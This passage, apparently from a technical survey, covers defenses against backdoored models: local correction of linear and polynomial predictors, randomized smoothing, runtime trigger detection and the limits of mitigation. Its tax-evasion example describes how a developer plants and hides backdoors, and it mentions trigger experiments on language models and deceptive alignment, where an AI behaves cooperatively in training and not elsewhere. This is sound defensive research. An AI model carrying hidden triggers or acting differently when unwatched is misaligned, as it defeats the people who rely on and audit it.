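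Symmetry also makes the estimator unbiased. Reflecting every value about h(x*) leaves the distribution unchanged but reflects each batch median, so the expected median is h(x*). Other robust estimators converge faster, but Goldwasser and colleagues argue that this estimator's simplicity is an advantage in a security mechanism.

### What the improved mitigator gains

Theorem 7.7 combines these steps. It assumes a model within δ/n of the true label on at least 90% of inputs, and uses s labeled samples and at most 2s queries. The answer is correct on average for every x*, which is mean security, and with all but negligible probability its error is at most

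(1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4))·δ.

If s is √n·ln(n) and n is large enough, this is at most δ/n^(1/10). The error therefore grows by a factor of n^(9/10) instead of a factor proportional to n, and the number of labels is still much smaller than n.

"Large enough" is a severe condition, though. With this choice of s, the bound doesn't fall below δ/n^(1/10) until n is around 10^52. The proof bounds the failure probability by 4·exp(−ln(s)²/1,152), which is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until s reaches about 2 × 10^17. A defender can accept less precision, but Theorem 8.1 still requires about 500 million labels for an error of δ with the one-in-100-million failure rate of the earlier example. The algorithm may work well with far fewer, since the proof uses loose constants, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

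The removal of bias is therefore a more important advance than the smaller error, because it doesn't depend on n being large.

### Whether retraining would be easier

Correcting a linear model may be unnecessary, because linear models are among the easiest to train. An affine function of 100 inputs has 101 coefficients, so 101 exact labels are enough to determine it, and a few times that number is usually enough if the labels have some noise.

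Goldwasser and colleagues answer that learning a linear function from scratch requires a number of labeled samples proportional to n, while the basic mitigator uses none. Fleming and Yoshida prove that even testing whether a function is linear takes on the order of n samples if the tester can't choose the inputs. Any set of labels on fewer than n random points fits some linear function, so the samples can't show whether the true function is linear. A tester that can choose its inputs needs a number of samples that doesn't depend on n.

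However, the IRS also needs labels to check the accuracy of Eve's model. To be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 1%, it would have to test the model on about 300 audited returns without finding an error. That is more than the 101 exact labels that determine the function when n is 100. Using Eve's model saves a substantial number of labels only when n is in the thousands, because the number needed for checking doesn't grow with n.

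The defender could also save labels by learning a complete clean model instead of correcting predictions one at a time. It could query Eve's model at random inputs and fit an affine function to the answers, using a method that tolerates a few percent of wildly wrong values. This would take no labels beyond those used for checking. With 100 input variables, a few thousand queries should be plenty. The local mitigator uses about 10,000 queries for a single prediction, so it would need about a trillion to correct 100 million tax returns.

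Local correction uses fewer queries only when n is large. With a million inputs, fitting the whole function takes at least 1,000,001 queries, and solving the resulting equations by ordinary elimination takes on the order of 10^18 steps. The local mitigator makes at most 12,800 queries per prediction, which takes about 10^10 steps because each query involves a million numbers. It uses fewer queries in total for up to 78 predictions, and less computing time for many more predictions than that.

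However, the accuracy requirement also becomes stricter as n grows. With a million inputs and a target of $100, Theorem 7.1 requires the suspect model to be accurate to within $100/20,000,000, or one two-thousandth of a cent. The true labels must be equally close to an affine function. So the basic mitigator saves the most work when the task has very many inputs, the truth is almost exactly linear, the model is extremely precise, and the defender needs only a few predictions.

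## Correcting one prediction when the truth is nearly a polynomial

Local correction can save far more labels for polynomials than for linear functions, because a degree-3 polynomial in 100 inputs has up to 176,851 coefficients. Algorithm 5 of Goldwasser and colleagues corrects one prediction of such a model with four queries per round and no labeled samples, but the model's answers must be extremely precise.

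### From two points on a ray to d + 1

As in the linear case, the inputs are uniform over a known convex region inside the unit ball. The true labels must lie within a small tolerance δ₀ of some polynomial h of total degree at most d, on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The suspect model must be equally close to the labels, and ε can be at most 1/(20d). To correct the prediction at x*, the algorithm repeats these steps s times:

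1. Draw a point uniformly from the region, then use the correlated sampling lemma to draw d more points on the ray from x* through it. Each of the d + 1 points is uniform on its own.
2. Query the suspect model at all of them.
3. Express each point's distance from x* as a fraction r of the ray's length.
4. Find the one polynomial in r, of degree at most d, that passes through the d + 1 answers, and record its value at r = 0.

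The output is the median of the s recorded values.

Along the ray, h has the form α₀ + α₁r + … + α_d·r^d, where α₀ is h(x*), the value the defender wants. Each answer gives one linear equation for these coefficients. The matrix of this linear system is a Vandermonde matrix with rows (1, r, r², …, r^d). It is invertible whenever the distances are all different, and multiplying the answers by its inverse gives the coefficients.

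### Why nearby points make interpolation unstable

In a finite field, any d + 1 distinct points on a line work equally well, because an answer is either right or wrong. Real-valued answers can also be slightly off, and the effect of a small error depends on how far apart the points are. In 100 dimensions, the points cluster at the far end of the ray.

For n = 100 and d = 3, the four distances that divide the probability into fifths are 0.984, 0.991, 0.995 and 0.998. If the model's answers at these points are f₁ to f₄, the estimate at x* is about

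(0.96·f₁ − 5.14·f₂ + 7.76·f₃ − 3.57·f₄) × 1,000,000.

The exact weights sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 17.4 million, compared with 182 in the linear example. If each answer is off by one cent in the worst direction, the estimate is off by $174,000.

The weight of point j is the product of rᵢ/(rᵢ − rⱼ) over the other d points. Halving all the gaps therefore makes the weights about 2^d times larger, so the proof has to show that the gaps are rarely tiny. Claim 7.11 does this with an argument like the one for the birthday problem:

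- Divide the ray into 20d² intervals, each equally likely to contain a given point. For d = 3, there are 180.
- Two points land in the same interval or in neighboring ones with probability at most 3/(20d²), which is 1/60 for d = 3.
- There are d(d + 1)/2 pairs of points, so the expected number of such close pairs is at most 1/6 for any d. For d = 3 it is at most 1/10.
- With probability at least 5/6, every two points therefore have a whole interval between them. The shortest interval is the last one, where the points are densest, and its length is at least 1/(40nd²).

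A bound proved by Walter Gautschi in 1962 limits how much the inverse of the Vandermonde matrix can magnify the largest error in the answers. The factor is at most the maximum over j of the product of (1 + rᵢ)/|rᵢ − rⱼ| over all i ≠ j. Each numerator is at most 2, so with the gaps above, the factor is at most (80nd²)^d.

The suspect model differs from h by more than 2δ₀ on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs. At least one of the d + 1 answers is that far off with probability at most (2d + 2)ε, which is at most 1/5. A round therefore has accurate answers and well-spaced points with probability at least 1 − 1/5 − 1/6 = 19/30. Theorem 7.12 sets

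δ₀ = δ₁/(4(80nd²)^d),

which keeps the error of such a round to at most δ₁/2. (The formula in the printed theorem could also mean that δ₁/4 is multiplied by (80nd²)^d, but the proof only works if δ₁ is divided by it.) The median is just as accurate unless at least half of the rounds fail, and the proof bounds the probability of this by e^(−s/200). The result is cutoff loss security with h as the canonical model.

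For d = 3 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, this bound requires about 2,760 rounds, or 11,000 queries. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound, to the 19/30 figure reduces this to about 390 rounds, or 1,560 queries.

### How precise the model has to be

For n = 100 and d = 3, the theorem divides the target error by 4 × 72,000³, or about 1.5 × 10^15. If the IRS wants an estimate accurate to $100, Eve's model must be within $0.00000000000007 of the true label on 59 of every 60 inputs, and the true labels must be equally close to a cubic polynomial.

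Double-precision numbers, the standard format for scientific computing, have about 16 significant digits. This is barely enough if the labels are no larger than the target error. Near $21,000, the gap between neighboring double-precision numbers is about 50 times the permitted error, so a model that returns answers in this format can't follow a cubic polynomial closely enough.

The figure of 1.5 × 10^15 is a worst-case bound. It is calculated as if every gap between the four points were as small as the shortest interval allows, which is impossible for four points on a line. It also bounds the error in all four coefficients, although the defender uses only the first. With the typical spacing above, the error grows by a factor of at most 17.4 million. Because the weights depend only on the distances, a defender could also discard badly spaced points before querying the model, as the linear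 mitigator does.

But better spacing can't completely fix the problem, because Eve can extend her attack on the linear mitigator by replacing the straight-line error with a Chebyshev polynomial. Among polynomials of a given degree that stay between −1 and 1 on an interval, Chebyshev polynomials grow the fastest outside it.

Suppose the labels follow h exactly. For n = 100, 59 out of 60 inputs are in the last 4% of their ray from x*. Eve makes the model's error a cubic function of r that never exceeds one cent on that stretch but reaches $4,660 at r = 0. In every round, the algorithm fits the sum of h and this error perfectly, so every estimate, and therefore the median, is off by $4,660.

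The table compares the theorem's error factor with what this attack achieves for n = 100:

| Degree | Coefficients | Queries per round | Error factor in Theorem 7.12 | Factor the attack achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 2 | 32,000 | 67 |
| 2 | 5,151 | 3 | 4.1 × 10^9 | 5,900 |
| 3 | 176,851 | 4 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 466,000 |
| 4 | 4,598,126 | 5 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 35 million |

The true factor for Algorithm 5 is between the last two columns. Even at degree 2, an estimate accurate to within $100 requires a model accurate to within two cents.

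If a task did allow this much precision, the IRS would need far fewer labels. For d = 3, if Eve's model made no errors on about 180 labeled inputs, the IRS could be 95% sure that the model meets the error limit of 1/60. Learning the polynomial takes about a thousand times as many labels. The IRS could also fit a complete cubic to Eve's answers without further labels, but that would take at least 176,851 queries, and solving the equations by ordinary elimination would take on the order of 10^15 steps.

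### Some of the loss is unavoidable

Goldwasser and colleagues show in Remark 7.13 that part of this error growth is unavoidable for any method that has to recover the true polynomial from queries alone. They compare two polynomials on the unit ball, for an even degree d:

h₀(x) = 0 and h₁(x) = (1 − |x|²)^(d/2),

where |x| is the distance from the center. At the center, h₀ is 0 and h₁ is 1. But in many dimensions nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its surface, where h₁ is almost 0 too. The two polynomials differ by n^(−d/4) or more on at most a fraction e^(−√n/2) of inputs.

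Take n = 100 and d = 4. The polynomials then differ by 0.01 or more on only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of the ball. Suppose Eve delivers a model that always returns 0. Whether the truth is h₀ or h₁, the model is accurate to within 0.01 on about 99.5% of inputs, and a mitigator that can only query the model gets the same answers. The correct value at the center is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so the mitigator's output there must be off by at least ½ in one of them, which is 50 times the model's 0.01 error bound. In general, the error must grow by a factor on the order of n^(d/4). Goldwasser and colleagues say a more elaborate argument covers mitigators that also have labeled samples.

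The 50 in this example is far below the theorem's 10^21, but other convex regions are worse than the ball. One is the cone from the linear case, with x* at its tip. If Eve's error is a polynomial in the distance from the tip along the cone's axis, it is also a polynomial in the inputs, so it could be part of the truth. With n = 100 and d = 4, the Chebyshev polynomial from the table can stay within one cent of zero on 79 out of 80 inputs and still reach about $350,000 at the tip. If Eve again delivers a model that always returns 0, any method that only queries it must multiply the error by at least 17 million. For a fixed degree, both this factor and the one in Theorem 7.12 grow as n^d.

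These lower bounds apply to exact recovery, where the answer must be close to the true polynomial at every input. Algorithm 5 achieves this, but secure mitigation only requires answers close to a canonical function, so the bounds don't rule out a secure mitigator with less error growth.

### When the input distribution is unknown

Algorithm 5 works only for uniform inputs on a known region. *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* gives an algorithm that works for any input distribution it can sample from. The algorithm decides whether a function is a polynomial of degree at most d or differs from every such polynomial on a noticeable share of inputs, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on n.

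The tester includes a self-corrector, which first handles points p within a distance (3d)^−6 of the origin. It draws a normally distributed vector q and combines the function's values at p + q, p + 2q, …, p + (d + 1)q. For d = 3, the weights are 4, −6, 4 and −1. The weights are small because p is only one step of q away from the nearest queried point, which is possible because the inputs range over all of space. Since p is so close to the origin, adding it hardly changes the distribution of the queries.

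The self-corrector handles a point further out by correcting d + 1 points near the origin and extrapolating from them. With d = 3, the central ball has a radius of 1/531,441, while a typical normally distributed point in 100 dimensions is 10 from the origin, more than five million times the ball's radius. Errors in a cubic grow with the cube of this ratio, which is on the order of 10^20.

The full error factor is far larger: 2^((2n)^O(d))·R^d, where R is the radius of a ball that contains nearly all the inputs. Even if the O(d) in the exponent were exactly d, the first part would be 2^8,000,000 for n = 100 and d = 3. Much of this factor comes from proving that a function close to some low-degree polynomial on each line is close to a single low-degree polynomial everywhere. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this step because they assume the polynomial exists.

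A factor this large matters less for its original purpose of allowing for rounding errors, because a computer can make those exponentially smaller by storing more digits. But the guarantee requires the function to be close to a polynomial at every point. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, this assumes that there is no backdoor, which random samples can't verify.

For exact answers, the tester's majority vote can correct a small share of arbitrary errors, but only if those errors are rare among the normally distributed points it queries. Eve's model may be accurate only on real filings. A tester can reject such a model, but a mitigator still has to produce a prediction.

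### Strings of bits and other grids

When every input is a string of zeros and ones, the defender can't choose points along a line. *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* gives a way to correct predictions in this case for polynomials of any fixed degree d, including real-valued ones, with a number of queries that grows roughly as (log n)^d. The method works if the share of wrong answers is below 1/2^(d+1), which is 1/16 for d = 3. No method can guarantee a unique answer beyond that limit, because two different polynomials of degree d can differ on as few as 1/2^d of the inputs. Nobody knows whether the number of queries could grow only as log n for every degree.

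Suppose the defender wants the value at the string of all zeros. The algorithm randomly divides the n bits into k groups, where k is much smaller than n, and queries only strings in which all the bits in a group are equal. Such a string looks uniformly random if the groups set to 1 are expected to contain almost exactly half of the bits.

Querying only strings for which the expected share of ones is exactly half is not enough. The expected share minus ½ is a polynomial of degree 1 that is 0 on all those strings but −½ at the all-zeros string, so a polynomial's values on them don't determine its value at the all-zeros string. The algorithm therefore makes some groups larger than others and queries strings for which the expected share is extremely close to half but not always equal to it. The paper shows how to choose the groups so that the deviation from half shrinks exponentially with k,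 which is why k only has to grow as log n.

This correction assumes every answer is either exactly right or wrong. Small errors would grow here too. If m is the number of ones in an n-bit string, the polynomial (2m/n − 1)^d is 1 or −1 at the all-zeros string. With n = 100 and d = 4, it is less than 0.005 on more than 99% of strings, because m is nearly always between 37 and 63. By the same argument as for the ball, any method that only makes queries must multiply errors by at least 100.

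*Eigenvalue Bounds for Symmetric Markov Chains on Multislices With Applications* (2025) extends local correction to grids where each coordinate has s possible values. The result covers sums of functions that each depend on only a few coordinates. The proof reduces the problem to strings of bits where each bit is 1 with probability 1/s instead of ½.

### Few queries or tolerance for small errors

On these discrete inputs, the number of queries needed for real-valued polynomials still grows with n. Researchers had long looked for a locally correctable code over the real numbers that avoids this growth. Such a code is a family of functions on a finite set of inputs for which a fixed number of queries can correct any value, even if an attacker has corrupted a fixed share of the values. In 2016, Zeev Dvir conjectured that no such code exists once the family has enough free coefficients.

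ChatGPT Astra, an OpenAI model, found a construction that disproves the conjecture. Dvir (2026), in *Constant query LCCs over the reals*, presents it. The code consists of low-degree polynomials on a grid of whole numbers. Straight lines can't work on a finite set like this. If lines with at least three points of the set connect every point to a fixed share of the others, a theorem in geometry forces the whole set into a space of few dimensions. (Algorithm 5 can use lines because its region contains infinitely many points.)

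The new corrector instead draws a random quadratic curve through x* that passes through several other grid points. A polynomial of degree d has degree at most 2d along such a curve, so 2d + 1 queries are enough. For d = 3, it makes seven queries and tolerates errors on 1/56 of the grid. With 100 variables, however, the construction needs a grid about 10^84 points wide.

Dvir notes that this corrector is also highly sensitive to small errors, because the points it queries are much closer to one another than to x*. For 100 variables and degree 3, its weights are on the order of 100^6, or a trillion. Some growth in the weights is inevitable. Ai, Dvir and colleagues (2012) proved in *Sylvester-Gallai type theorems for approximate collinearity* that, once the family is large enough, no code with a fixed number of queries can also handle small errors in all of its values. If the number of queries,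 the share of corrupted values and the size of the weights are all bounded, so is the number of free coefficients. For polynomials of degree d in n variables, the weights must grow at least as fast as n^(d/4), the same rate as in Remark 7.13.

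## How this differs from randomized smoothing and from detection at runtime

Algorithm 5 works only if the true function is almost exactly a polynomial and the model is accurate to a tiny fraction of a cent. Two other kinds of defense avoid these requirements. Randomized smoothing also queries the suspect model at random points, but only near the given input. Runtime detection takes one input and the model's full code, and decides whether that input triggers a backdoor.

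### Voting over noisy copies

Researchers developed randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial examples. To classify an input x, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate and runs the model f on the result to get a label. The defender repeats this many times with new noise and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move x without changing the result. Suppose there are two labels, and f gives the winning one to a share p of the noisy copies. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label at every point closer to x than

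R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so if σ = 0.5, R is about 0.64.

The proof is a worst-case argument. If an attacker moves x by δ, the noisy copies are centered at x + δ. Among all models that give the winning label to a share p of the copies around x, the share falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, its share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), which is above one half exactly when |δ| is less than R. Since such a model exists, p alone can't justify a larger radius. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it also holds for a model from Eve.

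The defender has to estimate p by sampling, which limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, a defender who accepts a 0.1% chance of error can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. Within a radius of 1, an attacker could change a single pixel by its full range, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of that range.

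Later methods have improved on this considerably. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 81% at a radius of 3 and made certification nearly ten times faster. (It measures distance by summing the absolute changes to the input, so its radii aren't comparable with those from 2019.) However, it approximates the network near each input by a linear function, which a malicious developer might be able to exploit. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to replace the single noise level that Cohen and colleagues use for all inputs. Certificates can also underestimate robustness. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a smoothed classifier resisted real attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates guaranteed.

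### Averaging the answers of a suspect model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues adapted smoothing to backdoors in their 2022 paper. They consider labels between −1 and 1, and replace the model's answer h(x) with h̃(x), the average of its answers at noisy copies of x. Their Theorem 7.1 has two parts:

- **Robustness.** For any model h, the smoothed answers at x and y differ by at most 3.84·|x − y|/σ.
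- **Accuracy.** Suppose the truth changes by at most L per unit of distance, and inputs are uniform over a region of finite volume in d dimensions. Smoothing then adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error.

The printed proof of the first part omits a term, but the claim is true. Using the total variation distance between the two noise distributions gives a better constant, 0.8 instead of 3.84.

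The number of queries doesn't depend on d. About 2,900 are enough to estimate h̃(x) to within 0.1, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The IRS can also check the accuracy itself by measuring the smoothed model's loss on its own labeled returns.

Smoothing can stop Eve's tax evasion service if her secret changes are small compared with σ. In the black-box backdoor of the 2022 paper, for instance, the trigger is a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Random noise garbles the signature, so the model treats nearly all the noisy copies as ordinary inputs. But if Eve knows σ, she can make larger changes, or add an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. The IRS could add more noise, but that would increase the error.

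Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give an example where this trade-off is favorable. For a model with average error ε, a ground truth with L = d^(−3/4), and noise with σ = ε·d^(1/4), the smoothed model's error is at most 3ε. An attacker has to flip a number of input bits proportional to √d to change its output by more than ¼. But the protection is useful only in very high dimensions. With ε = 0.1 and bits of 0 or 1, even the better constant doesn't guarantee protection against a single flipped bit until d is about a million.

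### Corrupting a whole neighborhood

Smoothing does not stop Eve's other scheme, the secret whitelist. Suppose inputs are uniform over the unit ball in 100 dimensions, and the favored taxpayer's return x* is at the center. Eve's model mislabels every input within distance ½ of x*. This region is again only 2^−100 of the ball's volume, so the errors don't noticeably change the model's loss.

If the IRS uses noise with σ = 0.04, a typical noisy copy is 0.4 away from x*, and about 99.97% of the copies fall inside the corrupted ball, so the vote returns Eve's label. The certificate is still valid, with a radius of about 0.14, because it guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same label as x*, not that the label is correct.

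Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. If the IRS accepts a loss of 1%, Eve can corrupt everything in the ball of radius 0.95 around x*, which holds only 0.6% of the volume. The IRS would need a σ of around 0.1 to get most of the copies out of that ball. About half of the copies would then fall outside the unit ball, where nobody has measured the model's accuracy.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues distinguish their method from smoothing by where it queries the model. Their local mitigators spread queries over the whole input distribution, while smoothing queries only points near x*, all of which Eve can corrupt with almost no loss in overall accuracy. They also cite work showing that an attacker can defeat smoothing just by poisoning the training data, even if the training is otherwise honest.

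On the other hand, smoothing doesn't need a global formula for the true labels. It only needs the true label to rarely change within the range of the noise. This is plausible for photographs, whereas nobody has a low-degree polynomial that distinguishes cats from dogs. Smoothing also works with large existing networks if they are accurate on noisy inputs. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. The IRS would have to ask Eve to do the same, then check the result.

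### A game of catching the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who waits until a particular input arrives and then decides whether it triggers a backdoor. The impossibility results for detection don't rule this out, because they concern a defender who has to judge the model without being given a triggering input. The paper, which appeared at the ITCS conference in 2025, defines success through a game about a class F of functions with yes-or-no labels:

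1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that differs from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The defender can see the function's code and draw random inputs from D, but the labels for those inputs come from the function that may be backdoored. In the tax example, x* would be the return of a random taxpayer who approaches Eve just before she delivers the model.

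The attacker has to choose f before learning x*. Otherwise, defense could be impossible even for very simple classes. Suppose F contains the functions that are 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew x* could make f equal 1 at x* and f* equal 1 at another random input. The defender would then see a random input and a function that is 1 at an unrelated random input in both cases, and could only guess.

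### Relearning and voting

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest d such that functions in F can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against any attacker. They also prove that for any defender, some attacker limits the defender's probability of winning to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or 1/2, whichever is larger.

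Rules that compare a weighted sum of 100 yes-or-no inputs with a threshold have a VC dimension of 101. For these rules, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time if ε is 0.001%. If ε is 1%, no defender can beat a coin flip against every attacker.

The winning defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the label of the input being checked. The sample must be small enough that, with probability at least 80%, it contains no input where f and f* differ. The prediction then depends only on clean labels and probably matches the value of f. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's output. For ε of one in 100,000, each prediction uses 20,000 inputs.

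The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, but an efficient learning algorithm can replace it if ε is small enough. Every class that is efficiently learnable from random examples is therefore efficiently defendable. The reverse isn't true in general. No efficient algorithm can learn a class of random functions, but any two functions in it usually differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a suitable f* and the defender wins by never raising the alarm.

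Christiano and colleagues also describe an alternative that comes closer to canonicalization, which requires that the output hardly depend on which accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender draws one function from F at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with its distance from the suspect function f, and compares the two functions' answers. Replacing f with f* changes the probability of drawing any particular function by a factor of at most e^(2mε), where m controls how quickly the probability falls. This is the same form of guarantee as differential privacy. But they choose m = 1/ε, so the factor can be as large as e², or about 7.4, which is too large for secure mitigation.

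### Decision trees and obfuscated programs

For some classes, the defender can win without relearning anything. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. When all inputs are equally likely, Christiano and colleagues' defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input and flags it if the path to the leaf is too long.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender accepts a 1% chance of losing. The alarm goes off if the input's path tests 17 or more different bits. A random input reaches any given leaf that deep with probability at most 2^−17, so 1,000 such leaves cause false alarms on less than 1% of random inputs.

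If x* is a trigger, f and f* disagree on it, and so they disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees. If x*'s paths in f and f* test a and b different bits, those inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total. The theorem requires ε to be below one in ten billion here, so a + b must be at least 34. Since x* was random when the attacker chose f, its path in f tests at most 16 bits with probability over 99%. Its path in f* must then test at least 18, which sets off the alarm.

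This limit on ε is much stricter than the Fourier mitigator's, which is about one error in 38 million for trees of depth ten on 1,024 bits. But the check runs the tree only once, while learning requires many examples.

The check works because the trigger is visible in the tree's structure. Triggers can be harder to find in other programs. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that differs from a simple one on exactly one input. Each of its gates still receives every combination of input values at least one eighth of the time, so a defender who looks for unusual activity at single gates finds nothing.

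For general programs, efficient defense is impossible under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They can be used to build a pseudorandom function, whose values look random to anyone without its secret key. The second is that programs can be obfuscated so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behavior was obfuscated.

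The attacker's clean function f is an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function. For f*, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which gives the right value everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the value there. The attacker then writes the wrong value for x* into the program and obfuscates the result.

The proof uses an intermediate program that has the punctured key but the right value at x*. This program behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation hides the difference. Replacing the right value with the wrong one is also undetectable, because both look equally likely to anyone who has only the punctured key. Therefore, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even with the complete code.

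An attacker who can only poison training labels can't use this construction because, as Kaneko points out, they never choose the function directly. Kaneko tried to install triggers with secret keys in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger rule both succeeded when the key was a single secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

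### Compared with canonicalization

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the runtime game reverses several of their own choices:

| | Canonicalization | Runtime detection game |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input x* | The attacker | Chance |
| Who picks the distribution and the truth | Nature | The attacker |
| Noise in the true labels | Allowed | None |
| What the suspect model can be | Any function with low loss | A function from the same class as the truth |
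| Access to the model's code | Not needed | Full |
| Access to true labels | Yes, in some constructions | No |
| Exact recovery of the true label | Not required | Required, in effect |

The last row holds because the labels are yes or no, so a defender who knows whether the suspect function is wrong at x* also knows the correct label.

In canonicalization, the attacker doesn't choose the ground truth, so the hardness result from obfuscation doesn't carry over. That result requires a ground truth that looks random, and an attacker can't make taxes follow such a rule. If taxes follow a nearly linear rule, the local mitigator has the same guarantee however much Eve obfuscates her model, because it doesn't use the model's code.

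Assuming a random trigger, by contrast, makes the defender's task easier than it would be in practice. Eve can choose her customers, and she would prefer people with unusual returns. Christiano and colleagues see a similar problem in deceptive alignment, the application that motivated their work. There, an AI system behaves cooperatively in training and uncooperatively elsewhere, and the inputs on which it misbehaves may not be a random sample. They also doubt that relearning would help, since a similar learning process produced the deceptive system. They are more hopeful about methods that examine how a model computes its answer, as the decision tree check does, but they have few examples of such methods.

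## When no such defense can beat retraining

A mitigator's only advantage over someone retraining from scratch is that it can query a mostly correct function at any input, while retraining uses labels only at random inputs. Mitigation can therefore be more efficient than retraining only on tasks where choosing the inputs makes learning easier.

To find tasks where the IRS can't beat retraining, suppose Eve is honest and her model gives the true label everywhere. If the IRS can't beat retraining with that model, it can't with a backdoored one either.

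### Defenses for every input distribution

Nobody knows the exact distribution of tax returns, so the IRS would like a method that works for any distribution. Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, proved that queries save such a method almost no computing time. The theorem concerns agnostic learning, where the labels need not follow any rule exactly. The learner has to find a function whose error is at most ε above that of the best function in some class. Feldman's proof turns any learner that uses queries and works for every input distribution into one that uses only random samples:

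1. Draw m labeled samples, with m on the order of (d·log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². Here δ is the accepted risk of failure, and d is the VC dimension of the class combined with the functions the learner may output.
2. Treat this list as the whole population, so that every return on it is equally likely and no other return ever occurs.
3. Run the original learner on this small population. If it queries a return on the list, give the label from the list. If it queries any other return, answer 1.
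4. Output the function it finds.

The made-up answers in step 3 don't affect any function's error in the small population, because inputs off the list have probability zero there. The learner works for every distribution, including this one, so its output's error on the list is within ε/2 of the best possible. With m samples, errors on the list differ from errors in the real population by at most ε/4. This difference can count twice, once for the output and once for the best function, so the output's error in the real population exceeds the best possible by at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε.

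The theorem limits how much computing time a defense can save, but not how many labels it can save. For d = 101 and ε = 1%, m is about nine million before constant factors. The IRS could still save audits by having Eve's model label unaudited returns and training a new model on them, but the new model might then inherit some of Eve's choices.

Knowing that the truth follows a rule exactly doesn't help the defender, though it can help an ordinary learner who can make queries. Feldman describes a standard example in which each rule comes with an encoded copy of itself, stored as the labels of inputs that almost never occur. A learner can read the copy by querying those inputs, but random samples almost never reveal any of it. Eve's model only has to be accurate on real returns, however, so she can overwrite the copy without noticeably raising her loss. A mitigator has to tolerate arbitrary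 answers at inputs that never occur, such as the made-up answers in step 3.

The proof doesn't work for methods that only have to handle uniform inputs. If inputs are 20 bits long, a list of 10,000 covers less than 1% of them, so the small population is at a total variation distance of about 0.99 from uniform, and the learner's guarantee doesn't cover it. The Goldreich–Levin search, for instance, queries uniformly random strings. With 1,024 bits, practically none of them would be on the list, and the search would get the answer 1 every time.

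Feldman also proved that queries do help with uniform inputs, assuming that one-way functions exist. The construction splits each input into two parts, z and x. The label is a pseudorandom bit that depends on z, multiplied by the parity of a subset of the bits of x. In a random sample almost every z is new, so the labels look random. A learner with queries can hold z fixed and vary x, which leaves only the parity or its negative. The Goldreich–Levin search then finds the subset. In the full construction, that subset encodes the secret keys for other parts of the input space.

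### Labels with no structure

Even when the input distribution is known, a defense cannot beat retraining if the label of one input gives no information about the label of any other. In Lemma 5.2, Goldwasser and colleagues consider n-bit inputs that are all equally likely, each with a yes-or-no label set by a coin toss. Suppose a mitigator uses k labeled samples and q queries to an honest model, with k and q each at most 2ⁿ/4. Then a learner without queries can reach the same loss with O(k + q) samples.

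The mitigator's best strategy is to keep a lookup table of every label it has seen and guess the rest. The table has at most k + q entries. A learner that draws 2(k + q) random samples sees, on average, at least k + q different inputs, so it can fill a table of the same size.

There are 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. After 10,000 labeled samples and 200,000 queries, the table covers about 20% of them. Guessing the others gives a loss of about 40%. Without queries, covering the same number of inputs takes about 234,000 samples, because some inputs come up more than once.

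This comparison counts a query the same as a labeled sample, although 200,000 queries cost the IRS far less than 200,000 audits. But the lemma uses only the accuracy condition, and if the mitigator must also be secure, the queries don't help. Eve can reverse her model's answer on any return x* that the IRS hasn't audited, which raises the model's loss by less than one in a million. A secure mitigator has to behave almost identically in both cases, so it can't use her answer at x*, and her other answers contain no information about x*. Its label for x* is therefore no better than a random guess. With 10,000 labeled samples, it is right on at most about 50.5% of inputs, however many queries it makes, and the IRS could do as well without Eve's model by using a lookup table of those 10,000 labels.

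### What the positive results assume

The three main theorems avoid these limits by assuming the following:

| Mitigator | Inputs | True labels | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
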